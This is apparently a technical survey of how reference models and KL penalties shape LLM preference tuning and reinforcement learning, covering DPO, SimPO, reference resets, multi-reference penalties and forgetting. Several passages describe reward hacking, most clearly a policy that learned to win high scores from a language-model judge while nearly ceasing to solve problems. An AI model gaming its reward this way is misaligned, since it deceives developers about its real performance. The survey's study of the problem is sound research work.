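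This conclusion is probably too strong. The researchers used one small model, made a single pass through 5,000 training pairs, and didn't fully tune β. Apart from Phi-3-Medium, the references were also about equally good at ranking the pairs. The experiment measured ranking accuracy on fixed pairs, which Chen and colleagues found can rise while the model's own answers get worse. The results support a narrower conclusion, that among several competent chat models, the choice of reference has little effect on how well a small policy learns to rank pairs.

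All seven references were instruction-tuned or chat models. None of the experiments described here uses the same starting weights to compare a base model and the SFT model made from it as references. That would be the most important comparison for opinions and variety, where base and SFT models differ so much.

The benchmarks wouldn't reveal such an effect. A rise in the Mistral model's AlpacaEval score from 16 to 20 doesn't show whether the model picked up Mistral-Instruct's political leanings and refusal style or kept its own. A better test would be to ask each tuned model stance questions like those Bhatia and colleagues used. With DPO the differences might be small, because the reference enters the loss only through its margins on the recorded pairs. On subjects the pairs don't cover, the policy's defaults would come mostly from its starting weights. In RLHF the penalty applies to whatever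 the policy writes during training, so changing the reference could affect more of its behavior.

### Choosing among SFT checkpoints

A developer who has settled on a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model must still decide which checkpoint to use, since training saves many. The usual choice is the one with the lowest validation loss, meaning the one that gives the highest probability to example answers held out of training. In *Select Before Use*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that this often picks the wrong checkpoint for preference tuning. They attribute the problem to a conflict between the two stages, because SFT aims at imitation while preference tuning needs a model that can tell better answers from worse ones.

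For example, one checkpoint might assign a log-probability of −100 to a good answer and −95 to a bad one, while a later checkpoint assigns −110 and −120. The first checkpoint ranks the bad answer higher by 5 nats, and the later one ranks the good answer higher by 10. Validation loss is still lower for the first checkpoint, because it is computed only on good answers and doesn't measure how they rank against bad ones. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found such low ranking accuracy, even in models that had probably trained on the preferred answers.

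Li and colleagues propose an alternative, RewardRank, which estimates how far a checkpoint agrees with the preference objective before any preference tuning. It needs no training, so a developer can score every saved checkpoint and run preference tuning only from the best. On the recipe behind the Zephyr model, choosing the checkpoint this way raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% compared with the baselines. This is a relative increase, so a win rate of 10% would become 16.8%.

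The chosen checkpoint served as both the starting point and the reference, so the gain comes from the two roles combined. Rules like RewardRank, or the reward-model score that Ouyang and colleagues used for InstructGPT, are good at finding a checkpoint that will learn the recorded preferences easily. They don't measure how the checkpoint behaves on subjects the preferences don't cover, where its influence as a reference is greatest.

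### References that have lost rare behaviour

Developers often make a small model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger model. They then do preference tuning on the small model because that takes less compute. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that this order is a mistake because distillation tends to keep a model's common behaviours and lose its rare ones. If people want one of those rare behaviours, training has few chances to reward it because the distilled model seldom produces it. The distilled model is also the reference, so the penalty for departing from it discourages the policy from moving toward that behaviour.

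The first test of this used points in a plane. The true distribution had eight equal clusters, arranged in a square with nothing in the middle. A larger model with six clusters learned from samples of it, and a smaller model with three or four clusters was distilled from the larger one in a way that over-represented the larger model's most probable clusters. The target was one of the eight clusters, and the reward rose smoothly toward its centre. One pipeline distilled first and then tuned the small model, while the other tuned the larger model first and then distilled it to the same small size.

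Before any tuning, the larger model placed more than twice as many samples in the highest-reward region as the three-cluster model. Over 20 random seeds, tuning before distilling gave higher rewards, concentrated samples more on the target and varied less between runs than distilling first. This held for PPO, GRPO and DPO. Longer training didn't make up for distilling first. At β of 1 or more, distilling first sometimes covered more of the original distribution, but by spreading samples widely, and it largely missed the target.

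The second test used SmolLM2, a family of small language models. Cha and Cho treated the 1.7-billion-parameter version as the ground truth, trained a 360-million-parameter model on its output, and distilled that into a 135-million-parameter model. The reward was the probability that another small model gave to the text. As in the first test, tuning before distilling scored better on reward and closeness to the target, over three seeds. It also covered more of the original distribution with PPO, but with DPO, distilling first covered slightly more.

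This second test is weaker evidence about rare behaviour than it seems, because the model that supplied the reward had learned from low-temperature samples, which over-represent the most common text. The target was therefore typical writing, not rare behaviour that distillation might have removed. In both tests, the model that went through tuning first was also the larger one, and a larger model may simply learn more from the same reward.

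The tests also don't isolate the effect of the reference, because each pipeline used the same model as the starting point, the source of samples and the reference. For very rare behaviour, the source of samples may be the bigger obstacle. If a distilled model gives an answer once in a million attempts, that answer needs a reward advantage of 1.4 at β = 0.1, but only 0.14 at β = 0.01, to become as likely as all the model's other answers combined. But training has to sample about a million answers to find it once. Preference pairs written by other models would avoid this problem. Cha and Cho argue that DPO gives almost no weight to such pairs, but when the policy starts as a copy of the reference, their argument applies only later in training.

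There is still a good case for tuning before distilling, because distillation drops rare behaviour and tuning can first make the wanted behaviour common enough to be kept. This requires running preference tuning on a larger model. Similar losses can occur without any change in model size, as in the SFT models that Karouzos and colleagues studied.

### Several references at once

If every reference lacks something, combining a few might seem to be the answer. The obvious way is to penalise the policy for its divergence from each of them, with weights $\alpha_i$ that sum to one. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, worked out the exact solution. The key step is short:

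$$\sum_i \alpha_i\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_i) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\prod_i \pi_i(y \mid x)^{\alpha_i}}\right]$$

The product in the denominator is a weighted geometric mean of the references' probabilities. When rescaled to sum to one, it acts as a single reference, so any result for a single reference also applies to it.

A geometric mean is very sensitive to small numbers, so a low probability from either reference sharply lowers the combined probability. If one reference gives an answer a probability of 0.5 and the other gives it 0.01, the geometric mean with equal weights is about 0.07, while the ordinary average is 0.255. If either reference gives the answer a probability of zero, the combined reference does too.

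Aminian and colleagues also solved the version with the KL divergence turned around, called forward KL, which averages over the references' answers instead of the policy's. The combined reference is then the ordinary average, $\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\beta\, \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda(x) - r(x,y)}$$

where $\lambda(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This policy keeps some probability on everything that any of the references does.

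Le, Tran and colleagues (2024) introduced a third rule in *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*. They wanted a DPO loss for several references, but the exact solution was not yet known, so they optimised a lower bound on the objective. The bound leads to a harmonic mean, which is even more sensitive to small numbers. The table compares the three rules for a prompt with two possible answers, where the references give the less common one, B, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01.

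| Way of combining | B before rescaling | B after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (forward KL) | 0.255 | 25.5% |
| Geometric mean (usual KL penalties) | 0.071 | 9.1% |
| Harmonic mean (Le and colleagues) | 0.020 | 2.9% |

A near-veto is useful when B is instructions for a poison and one reference has learned not to give them, because the combination preserves that training. But it can also let a single narrow reference nearly remove a minority opinion or an unusual proof. If a base model expresses a minority view 20% of the time and an SFT model expresses it 1% of the time, their geometric mean gives 4.8% and their ordinary average gives 10.5%. A developer who adds the base model to restore lost variety would therefore recover less than half as much with the usual penalties as with ordinary averaging.

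References differ far more on whole answers than in these examples. Le and colleagues note that the log-probabilities that models from different families give the same text can differ by hundreds of nats, so they limit how far each extra reference may depart from the first one, which is also the starting model. In their main setting, the limit is about 5% of the first reference's log-probability when the two answers in a pair are similarly likely. For an answer with a log-probability of −300, that is 15 nats in either direction. Without a limit, training with Llama and Mistral as the two references became unstable. On the hardest of their small datasets, accuracy fell to 45%, compared with 54% for ordinary DPO and 61% with the limit.

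With it, their method beat ordinary DPO on all six preference datasets. On three large ones, a Llama model gained 3 to 5 percentage points of accuracy with Mistral as its second reference, while a Mistral model gained about 1 point or less with Llama as its second. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from the stronger of the two models. However, accuracy here meant how often the policy's margin exceeded its own reference's. Changing the reference changes this score even if the policy stays the same, so the two methods weren't measured on quite the same scale.

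Tests of general ability don't have this problem. With three references, the average over six tests was 1.0 to 1.3 points higher than with ordinary DPO, depending on the starting model. The largest gain was on school mathematics, where the Mistral model's score rose from 53.7% to 60.5%. For a model with only 1.1 billion parameters, a second reference from Mistral added just 0.2 points.

Wu and Echarghaoui got less encouraging results with their seven references. On SafeRLHF, ordinary DPO with any one of six references beat every method that combined all seven. On UltraFeedback, only one combined method did better than the single references, and not by a clear margin. The original method failed on UltraFeedback because its calculations broke down within the first five batches.

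Part of the trouble was that the method gives more weight to a reference with a larger gap between the two answers' probabilities, whether or not the preferred answer is the more probable one. Two similar rules that Wu and Echarghaoui tried gave most of the weight to Phi-3-Medium, which was the most overconfident of the seven references and often wrong. Weighting the references by accuracy worked better. Wu and Echarghaoui also suspect that using several penalties pulls the policy in conflicting directions and obscures the signal in the preference data. Their model and training set were again small, but so far the case for combining references is weak.

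### Penalising changes only among correct answers

Another approach keeps one reference and narrows the set of answers to which it applies. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for tasks where a program can check whether an answer is correct. Let $q$ be the reference's chance of answering correctly and $z$ the policy's. Write $\pi^{+}$ for a model's distribution over its correct answers alone, and $\pi^{-}$ for its distribution over the wrong ones. The forward KL divergence then splits into three parts:

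$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) = \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, z) + q\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi^{+}) + (1-q)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{-} \,\|\, \pi^{-})$$

The first part pulls the policy toward the reference's overall success rate, and the last pulls it toward the reference's mistakes. Neither is worth preserving, so the proposed penalty, CoKL, keeps only the divergence between the policy's and the reference's distributions over correct answers. The ideal policy is then always correct and gives each answer in the same proportion as the reference does among its correct answers.

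The paper proves that an ordinary penalty always leaves the ideal policy short of perfect accuracy when the reference makes mistakes. The shortfall depends on β and on the direction of the penalty. Suppose the reference is right 20% of the time and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy is right 99.98% of the time with the usual KL penalty, leaving almost no room for improvement, and 92% of the time with forward KL. At β = 1, it is right 40% of the time with the usual penalty and 45% with forward KL. All of these ideal policies also keep the reference's relative probabilities of correct answers, so any advantage of CoKL over a weak ordinary penalty must come from how training behaves in practice.

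In the main experiment, the researchers took three Qwen3 models already trained on mathematics and used reinforcement learning to improve their chat ability. The mathematics-trained model was the reference. The first number in each table cell is how much mathematical ability the model kept, where 100 is the level before chat training and 0 is the level after chat training with no penalty. The second is the improvement at chat, where 100 is the improvement from training with no penalty.

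| Penalty | 0.6B model | 1.7B model | 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual KL, all answers | 68 / 85 | 26 / 102 | −340 / 78 |
| Usual KL, correct answers only | 48 / 87 | 5 / 102 | 4 / 89 |
| Forward KL, all answers | 71 / 93 | 73 / 98 | 45 / 102 |
| Forward KL, correct answers only | 74 / 95 | 73 / 98 | 43 / 104 |
| CoKL | 72 / 101 | 75 / 101 | 46 / 104 |

The −340 means that the 4B model lost more mathematical ability with the usual penalty than with none, although this scale exaggerates differences when the gap between its two fixed points is small. CoKL has the best average of the two numbers at every size, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the next best method. The direction of the penalty mattered much more than the restriction to correct answers. Forward KL trains the policy on answers that the reference wrote, so in practice it works like rehearsal. When trained without that part of CoKL, the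 1.7B model kept only 4% of its mathematical ability.

CoKL needs a way to tell which answers are correct, but most preference tuning concerns tone, judgment or opinion, which no program can check. For graded rewards, the paper suggests counting every answer above some threshold as correct. In preference tuning, a reward model would assign the grades, and any good answer it scored below the threshold would lose the reference's protection.

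## Updating the reference during training, or dropping it

In most of the experiments so far, the reference stayed fixed throughout training. Developers can also replace it partway through with a recent copy of the policy, called a reference reset, or train without a reference.

### What repeated rounds add up to

Suppose training reaches its exact solution, the developer makes that solution the new reference, and training starts again with the same reward and the same β. The solution to round $k$ is then

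$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

Each earlier round has a solution of the same form. Substituting them in turn, back to the original reference $\pi_0$, gives

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{k\, r(x,y)}{\beta}\right) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta/k}\right)$$

This is the solution of a single run against $\pi_0$ with a penalty weight of β/k, so five rounds at β = 0.1 have the same ideal result as one run at 0.02. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) and *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) both derive this result.

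In the running example, the reference gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10%, and B earns 1 more reward. Five rounds at β = 1 go like this:

| Round | Share of B | KL from the previous round (nats) | KL from the original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 45% | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 69% | 0.12 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 86% | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 94% | 0.04 | 1.96 |

With a fixed reference, the policy would stop at 23% however long it trained. With resets, the policy moves at most 0.12 nats from the reference in each round, but it ends up 1.96 nats from the original. A policy that always gave B would be 2.30 nats from the original. The reference limits how far the policy moves in one round, but the total distance depends on how many rounds the developer runs.

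Two answers with exactly the same reward keep their relative odds from the original reference through any number of ideal rounds, but even a small difference in reward compounds. If the reward model accidentally scores one answer 0.1 higher than the other, at β = 0.1 its relative odds rise by a factor of 2.7 after one round and 148 after five.

A developer may also retrain the reward model between rounds. The exponent is then the sum of all the rounds' rewards, divided by β, so the first reward model's mistakes remain unless a later model's rewards cancel them. In the Bayesian reading, repeated rounds are ordinary updating if each brings new evidence, but reusing the same reward model for $k$ rounds counts the same evidence $k$ times.

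### Why real runs depart from the formula

In practice, training rounds usually stop before reaching the ideal solution, and a reset then makes the current policy the new reference. If the original reference favours one of two equally good answers by 3 to 1 and the policy has drifted to 6 to 1, the penalty pulls the policy back toward 3 to 1 under a fixed reference but holds it at 6 to 1 after a reset. Accidental drift can therefore build up even between equally good answers, where the formula for the ideal solution predicts no change.

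Resets can also do better than the formula suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model (the "gold" model) in place of human judges. The policy trained only against a smaller reward model, which had been trained on about 278,000 of the gold model's comparisons. One run of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model used β = 0.06 and a fixed reference, and another used β = 0.3 and reset the reference every 200 steps. By about step 1,200, the two runs had similar scores from the smaller reward model, roughly as the formula predicts, but the gold model scored the run with resets much higher.

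Lowering β from the start didn't reproduce the gain. Keeping the original reference and dividing β by 2, 3, 4 and so on in successive rounds didn't either, although it has the same series of ideal solutions as updating the reference. But the declining β beat a constant one, so part of the benefit may come from starting with a strong penalty and loosening it.

Ackermann and colleagues attribute the rest to what happens late in each round. After the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. Their reward model was more accurate on answers from such regions, presumably because many of its mistakes inflate the reward only for a narrow range of weights. Resetting the reference at that point keeps the next round near a region where the reward model works. Consistent with this, longer rounds worked better than frequent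 resets, though they used more compute. Ackermann and colleagues also penalise large gradients directly to counter reward hacking.

| Share of summaries beating the dataset's own, according to the gold model | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
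| DPO, resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

Gorbatovski and colleagues introduced TR-DPO, a version of DPO with resets, in 2024. Each reset returns every pair to a weight of one half, so training acts on it again. The method was meant to stop DPO from lowering the probability of preferred answers along with rejected ones, but it made almost no difference in this comparison. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from resets because it has no separate reward model, and so no narrow peaks for resets to avoid.

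The advantage with GRPO was also much less clear on general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both supplied the preferences and judged the results. A 0.5B Qwen model won 17.4% of comparisons with resets and 16.9% with a fixed reference, but a 3B model won 49.2% with resets and 52.8% with a fixed reference. For the 1.5B model, the researchers repeated the whole pipeline three times. Resets did worse than a fixed reference in the two runs with lower win rates (22.3% against 25.1%, and 27.1% against 27.6%) and better in the run with the highest (42.4% against 38.5%), which also had the most accurate reward model. Three runs are too few to be sure, but one would expect this pattern if resets mainly let a policy optimize its reward further.

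### Coverage collapse

Huang, Jiang and colleagues give a different argument for resets. They measure coverage by how many attempts a model needs, on average, to produce one of the highest-reward answers. Best-of-N sampling, which draws many answers from the base model and keeps the best, works well if the base model needs only a few attempts. Reinforcement learning from the same model may not, because the policy can come to need more attempts even as its average reward rises.

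Suppose, for example, that the policy gives an excellent answer (reward 1) 10% of the time, a decent one (0.9) 80% of the time and a useless one (0) 10% of the time, for an average reward of 0.82. In the simplest method, an answer's score changes by its probability times its advantage, so the excellent answer's score rises by 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 and the decent one's by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. After one step at a learning rate of 1, the average reward rises to 0.83, but the probability of the excellent answer falls from 10% to 9.7%.

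Huang, Jiang and colleagues prove that this effect can be extreme. They construct a problem with one prompt where the base model needs at most six attempts on average to find the best answer. During training, the number of attempts the policy needs grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where ε is the gap from the maximum reward that the developer will accept. Training then stalls because the policy hardly ever samples the answer it needs to learn from. The result holds with exact gradients and a separate adjustable score for every answer, so neither sampling noise nor interference between prompts causes the stall.

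A KL penalty toward the base model doesn't prevent the collapse, whatever its weight β. For the final policy to get within ε of the maximum, β must be at most roughly ε, and a penalty that weak starts to matter only after the best answer has become exponentially rare. As in the two-answer example, losing a minority answer adds very little to the penalty.

Resets allow β to stay large, which keeps every round close to its reference, while the rounds together still reach a high reward. If every round gets near enough to its own ideal solution, the final policy's average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

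$$\frac{\beta \log(2C)}{T}$$

where $T$ is the number of rounds and $C$ is the number of attempts the base model needs. With $C$ = 6, β = 1 and 100 rounds, that is 0.025. On at least 79% of prompts, the policy also gives a best answer at least half as often as the base model did, throughout training.

In that example, "near enough" means that each round must end within about 0.00000005 nats of its ideal solution. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but no real training run comes close to it. The researchers prove that complete algorithms, including simplified versions of PPO and of the method behind the Kimi models, can meet such conditions. Their proof assumes that the policy adjusts one set of weights on top of fixed features and that the reward depends linearly on the same features, whereas real post-training changes the features too. The theory also treats a whole answer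 as a single choice and doesn't cover tasks with many steps. The researchers constructed the collapse as a worst case, although they expect it to occur in more complex settings.

In this theory, a policy preserves coverage if it keeps the answers with the highest measured reward, even if it loses every other answer. The theory therefore supports resets as a way to reach a high reward, but not as a way to keep the base model's other behaviour. Enough rounds would remove that behaviour wherever it scored even slightly lower.

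### Resets in long training runs

NVIDIA used resets to keep a small reasoning model improving over about 16,000 GPU-hours. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes eight consecutive runs on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic and instruction following, nearly all with rewards that a program could check. The researchers started with a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the policy and cleared the optimiser's memory of past gradients.

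The clearest evidence comes from the end of the first run. Continuing without a reset led to a sharp drop in performance on programming problems from Codeforces, a competition site. Restarting with the same settings after a reset led to further improvement. But the researchers always reset the reference and the optimiser together, so either could be responsible. Later runs also changed the data, the reward, the number of samples per prompt or the length limit. The final gains were about 15 percentage points in mathematics and 55 in logic puzzles, though part of the logic gain came from learning to put answers in the required format.

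The formula can't explain why a reset would matter much in these runs, because β was only 0.0001. At that weight, an answer that is a million times rarer than another under the reference needs a reward advantage of just 0.0014 to become as common. The NVIDIA researchers nevertheless saw the KL term take over the loss as training went on. A possible reason is the way they estimated it. For each sample, the estimate is

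$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

which averages to the KL divergence but becomes enormous when the policy happens to sample something it has made much rarer than it was under the reference. If the ratio is 22,000, the penalty is about 2.2 even at β = 0.0001, more than the reward for a correct answer. A reset brings every ratio back to 1.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics without a KL penalty until its score on AIME 2024, a competition test, began to fall. The training reward kept rising, even though the same kind of answer check produced both numbers. They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the reference for a KL penalty. Penalty weights up to 0.1 only delayed the decline, and a weight of 1.0 stopped both the decline and the improvement.

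They also tried anchoring this continued training to the original base model, and report in a footnote, without figures, that performance deteriorated rapidly. This is weaker evidence against base models as references than it may seem, because the policy had already moved a long way from the base model. The penalty was therefore large from the first step, whereas it starts at zero for a policy that begins as a copy of its reference. The policy could reduce most of that penalty only by undoing what it had learned.

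ARMOR, the method they propose, uses the reference as a source of examples instead. Each group of sampled answers includes one correct answer written by the reference, and the training objective treats the group as coming from a mixture of the policy and the reference. Replacing the reference every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave better results than never replacing it. With ARMOR, the 7B model's score rose from 37.1% to 43.0% on AIME 2024 and from 15.2% to 18.1% on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 result is fairer because the researchers chose their checkpoints by AIME 2024 score.

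ARMOR also improved a model that started from a checkpoint past the peak, but that model never did as well as the one that started from the peak. A developer who resets on a timer, or only after scores have dropped, risks making a damaged model the new reference. Going back to the checkpoint with the best validation scores avoids that, at least for whatever the validation tests measure.

### Keeping a tie to the original model

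If the purpose of the reference is to preserve the original model's behaviour, a reset weakens that protection. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that resets offer no direct way to control how close the policy stays to the initial one. After a reset, the KL penalty measures only how far the policy has moved since that reset, so it can be low even when small movements over many resets have taken the policy far from the original.

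Developers could keep the original model in the penalty alongside the recent one. Suppose the penalty is a weighted average of two KL divergences, with weight $\alpha$ on the original reference and $1 - \alpha$ on the latest copy of the policy. Since such penalties combine as a geometric mean, the ideal solution to each round is

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0^{\,\alpha}\; \pi_{k-1}^{\,1-\alpha}\, \exp(r/\beta)$$

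If the rounds continue forever, this settles at

$$\pi_\infty \propto \pi_0\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\alpha\beta}\right)$$

If the original model gets 20% of the weight and β = 0.1, the policy can move no further over any number of rounds than it could in a single run at β = 0.02. Accidental drift between equally good answers also fades, because every round pulls the policy part of the way back to the original odds. None of the experiments above tried this. It would require memory and compute for a second frozen model, and might bring back some of the stalling that resets are supposed to fix. Measuring the KL divergence from the original model without penalising it takes fewer resources, and would at least show how far the policy has moved.

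### Preference tuning without a reference

SimPO, which Bhatia and colleagues compared with PPO and DPO, removes the reference from the DPO loss. It compares the average log-probability per token and replaces the reference margin with a fixed target γ:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)\right]$$

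where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. (β is just a scale factor in this formula, because there is no penalty for it to weight.) Every pair now has the same target, whichever answer the starting model favoured.

DPO and SimPO differ most clearly when raters are evenly split between two answers. DPO keeps the reference's odds between them. SimPO's loss is lowest when both answers have the same probability per token, so training removes the starting model's preference. On subjects that no pair covers, SimPO has no term that resists change, so only the starting weights can preserve the model's behavior. They can preserve a lot, and most stances outlasted SimPO in Bhatia and colleagues' experiments.

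ORPO also merges preference tuning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It trains a model to imitate the preferred answers, with an extra term that raises their odds relative to the rejected ones. A developer can apply it directly to a base model, so there may be no SFT model to serve as a reference. The imitation term keeps the text coherent, which means the preferred answers supply much of the default behaviour that a reference would otherwise provide.

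### Reinforcement learning without a KL penalty

The best-known method for training reasoning without a KL penalty is DAPO (2025), a variant of GRPO. It still uses clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved too far, typically by 20% or somewhat more, from its value under the policy that wrote the current batch of answers. Because clipping limits each update relative to the latest policy, it resembles resetting the reference at every batch. Changes can therefore compound, and a token that became 20% more likely relative to the alternatives in each of 100 batches would end up about 83 million times as likely relative to them.

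Ackermann and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 models with a fixed KL penalty and without one, under several kinds of reward. The mathematics rows give accuracy on school problems, and the last row gives the share of comparisons won against reference answers.

| Task and source of the reward | Before | Fixed KL penalty | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, program checks the answer, 0.5B | 3.0% | 44.2% | 52.1% |
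| Mathematics, program checks the answer, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.4% | 72.9% |
| Mathematics, language model judges, 0.5B | 3.0% | 24.2% | 20.7% |
| Mathematics, language model judges, 1.5B | 37.5% | 55.5% | 1.9% |
| Everyday instructions, learned reward model, 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 44.2% |

When a program checked the answers, dropping the penalty helped the smaller model and made little difference to the larger one. When a small language model judged the answers, the 1.5B policy trained without a penalty learned to get high scores from the judge and nearly stopped solving problems. The researchers hadn't tuned β for mathematics, so a weaker penalty might have closed the gap in the first row. The 1.5B results also come from single runs. Even so, the value of the penalty evidently depends heavily on how easily a policy can exploit the reward.

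The penalty can still help when the reward is reliable. In NVIDIA's experiments, the variety of the model's output collapsed early under plain GRPO without a penalty. A penalty of only 0.0001 reduced the problem, and so did DAPO's looser limit on raising a token's probability. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for removing the penalty applies mainly to base models, which have to change a lot to reason at length, and less to models that already reason well. But Huang, Wu and colleagues started from a base model, and their run also eventually declined without a penalty.

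### Whether a policy stays near its start anyway

Dropping the reference would matter less if reinforcement learning stayed close to the starting model without it. There is some reason to expect this. Suppose the starting model answers correctly a share $q$ of the time. For any policy that is always correct,

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0^{+}) + \log \frac{1}{q}$$

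where $\pi_0^{+}$ is the starting model's distribution over its own correct answers. The closest such policy is therefore $\pi_0^{+}$ itself, which keeps those answers in their original proportions. If the starting model is right 20% of the time, that policy is only 1.6 nats away. *RL's Razor* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on the policy's own samples tends toward solutions near this one, while supervised fine-tuning can end up arbitrarily far away, and that this explains why reinforcement learning forgets less.

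In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic puzzles. They then measured how much each model had lost on the other tasks, on harder mathematics and on two safety tests. GRPO improved the target task with little or no loss elsewhere, while supervised fine-tuning on answers from a larger model caused substantial losses. In most cases the KL penalty didn't explain why GRPO preserved other abilities, since removing it (β = 0 instead of 0.05) gave about the same balance of gains and losses. The exception was Llama models trained on instruction following.

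The researchers credit on-policy data, meaning answers the current policy has just written. They also fine-tuned models on the starting model's own correct answers, which caused more forgetting than GRPO for a similar gain. This weakens the argument from closeness, because those answers are samples from $\pi_0^{+}$, the closest possible target. A nearby target evidently isn't enough, and the steps taken toward it matter too. Generating fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting considerably.

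In longer training, on-policy data can itself cause forgetting. A prompt gives GRPO no training signal once every sampled answer to it is correct, so those answers are no longer reinforced while training on other prompts continues to change the policy. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by saving the successful answers from GRPO runs without a KL penalty, then fine-tuning fresh copies of the starting model on them, either in the order the runs had produced them or shuffled.

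For a 3B Qwen model on mathematics, training in the original order raised the average prompt's success rate by 15.6 percentage points at its best, but 7.9 of those points were lost by the end. With shuffled data, the gain was 14.0 points and the loss was 3.6. The model trained in order solved 51.9% of problems within 64 attempts, compared with 59.4% for the one trained on shuffled data. The overall success rate still rose in both cases, so a developer who watched only the average would have missed the losses. Mixing earlier successes back in raised the share of problems solved within 64 attempts by 7.2 points for the model trained in order. Replaying successes during actual reinforcement learning also reduced forgetting, with similar or better accuracy.

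These two studies are compatible, because a policy can keep its general abilities and still lose particular solutions. Chen, Razin and colleagues looked at average scores on other tasks after two passes through the data, whereas Shen and colleagues followed individual prompts within the task being trained. The Olmo 3 models are consistent with the more hopeful findings. Their reinforcement learning used no KL penalty, yet the RL-Zero line kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

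Apart from the two safety tests, all of this evidence is about abilities. It doesn't show whether a policy trained without a penalty keeps its tone, opinions or way of handling borderline requests. A reward for correct answers puts little pressure on these traits, but a reward model trained on human preferences constantly influences them.

### What published recipes do

Ackermann and colleagues, Huang, Jiang and colleagues and Huang, Wu and colleagues describe how a number of other developers treat the reference. Together with NVIDIA's own report, their accounts give this picture of reinforcement learning in open models and published methods:

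| Treatment of the reference | Examples |
|---|---|
| Keeps it fixed | Tulu 3 (2024) |
| Updates it during training | DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K1.5 and K2, NVIDIA's 1.5B reasoning model (all 2025); some versions of OAPL and KARL (2026) |
| Uses no KL penalty | DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero, GLM-4.5, Olmo 3 (all 2025) |

Kimi K2's loss has no separate KL penalty term, although Ackermann and colleagues list K2 among the models that still use a KL penalty. The loss trains the log-ratio between the new policy and the previous one to match each answer's reward, relative to the average reward for that prompt. This ties the policy only to a recent version of itself. DeepSeek-R1 has an explicit KL penalty, but its weight is only 0.001.

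Most of these recipes are for reasoning, where a program can often check the result, whereas most RLHF with a learned reward model keeps the penalty. Many models are trained with a reference in one stage and without one in another. Olmo 3's Think and Instruct models, for example, were trained with DPO, which has a reference in its loss, before reinforcement learning without the penalty, so "reference-free" describes only their last stage.

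## Whether closeness limits the damage from a wrong reward

Developers who keep the penalty mostly do so for safety. A reward model's scores can be trusted only for answers similar to those it was trained on. If the policy keeps giving such answers, the reward model's mistakes on other answers can't do much harm.

This argument supports staying close to the model that wrote the compared answers, which isn't necessarily the model with the best values or manners. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, whose preference data came from Qwen models, it would mean staying close to a mixture of a large Qwen model and a very small one. The argument doesn't justify choosing a reference because it is honest or careful.

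### Where the reward model is accurate

Tang and colleagues put the argument into a formula. Let $D_{\text{train}}$ be the distribution of prompts and answers behind the reward model's training data, $D_\pi$ the distribution that the policy produces, and $L$ the reward model's mean squared error on $D_{\text{train}}$. Then the average error in the policy's reward is at most

$$\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(D_\pi \,\|\, D_{\text{train}})}\;\sqrt{L}$$

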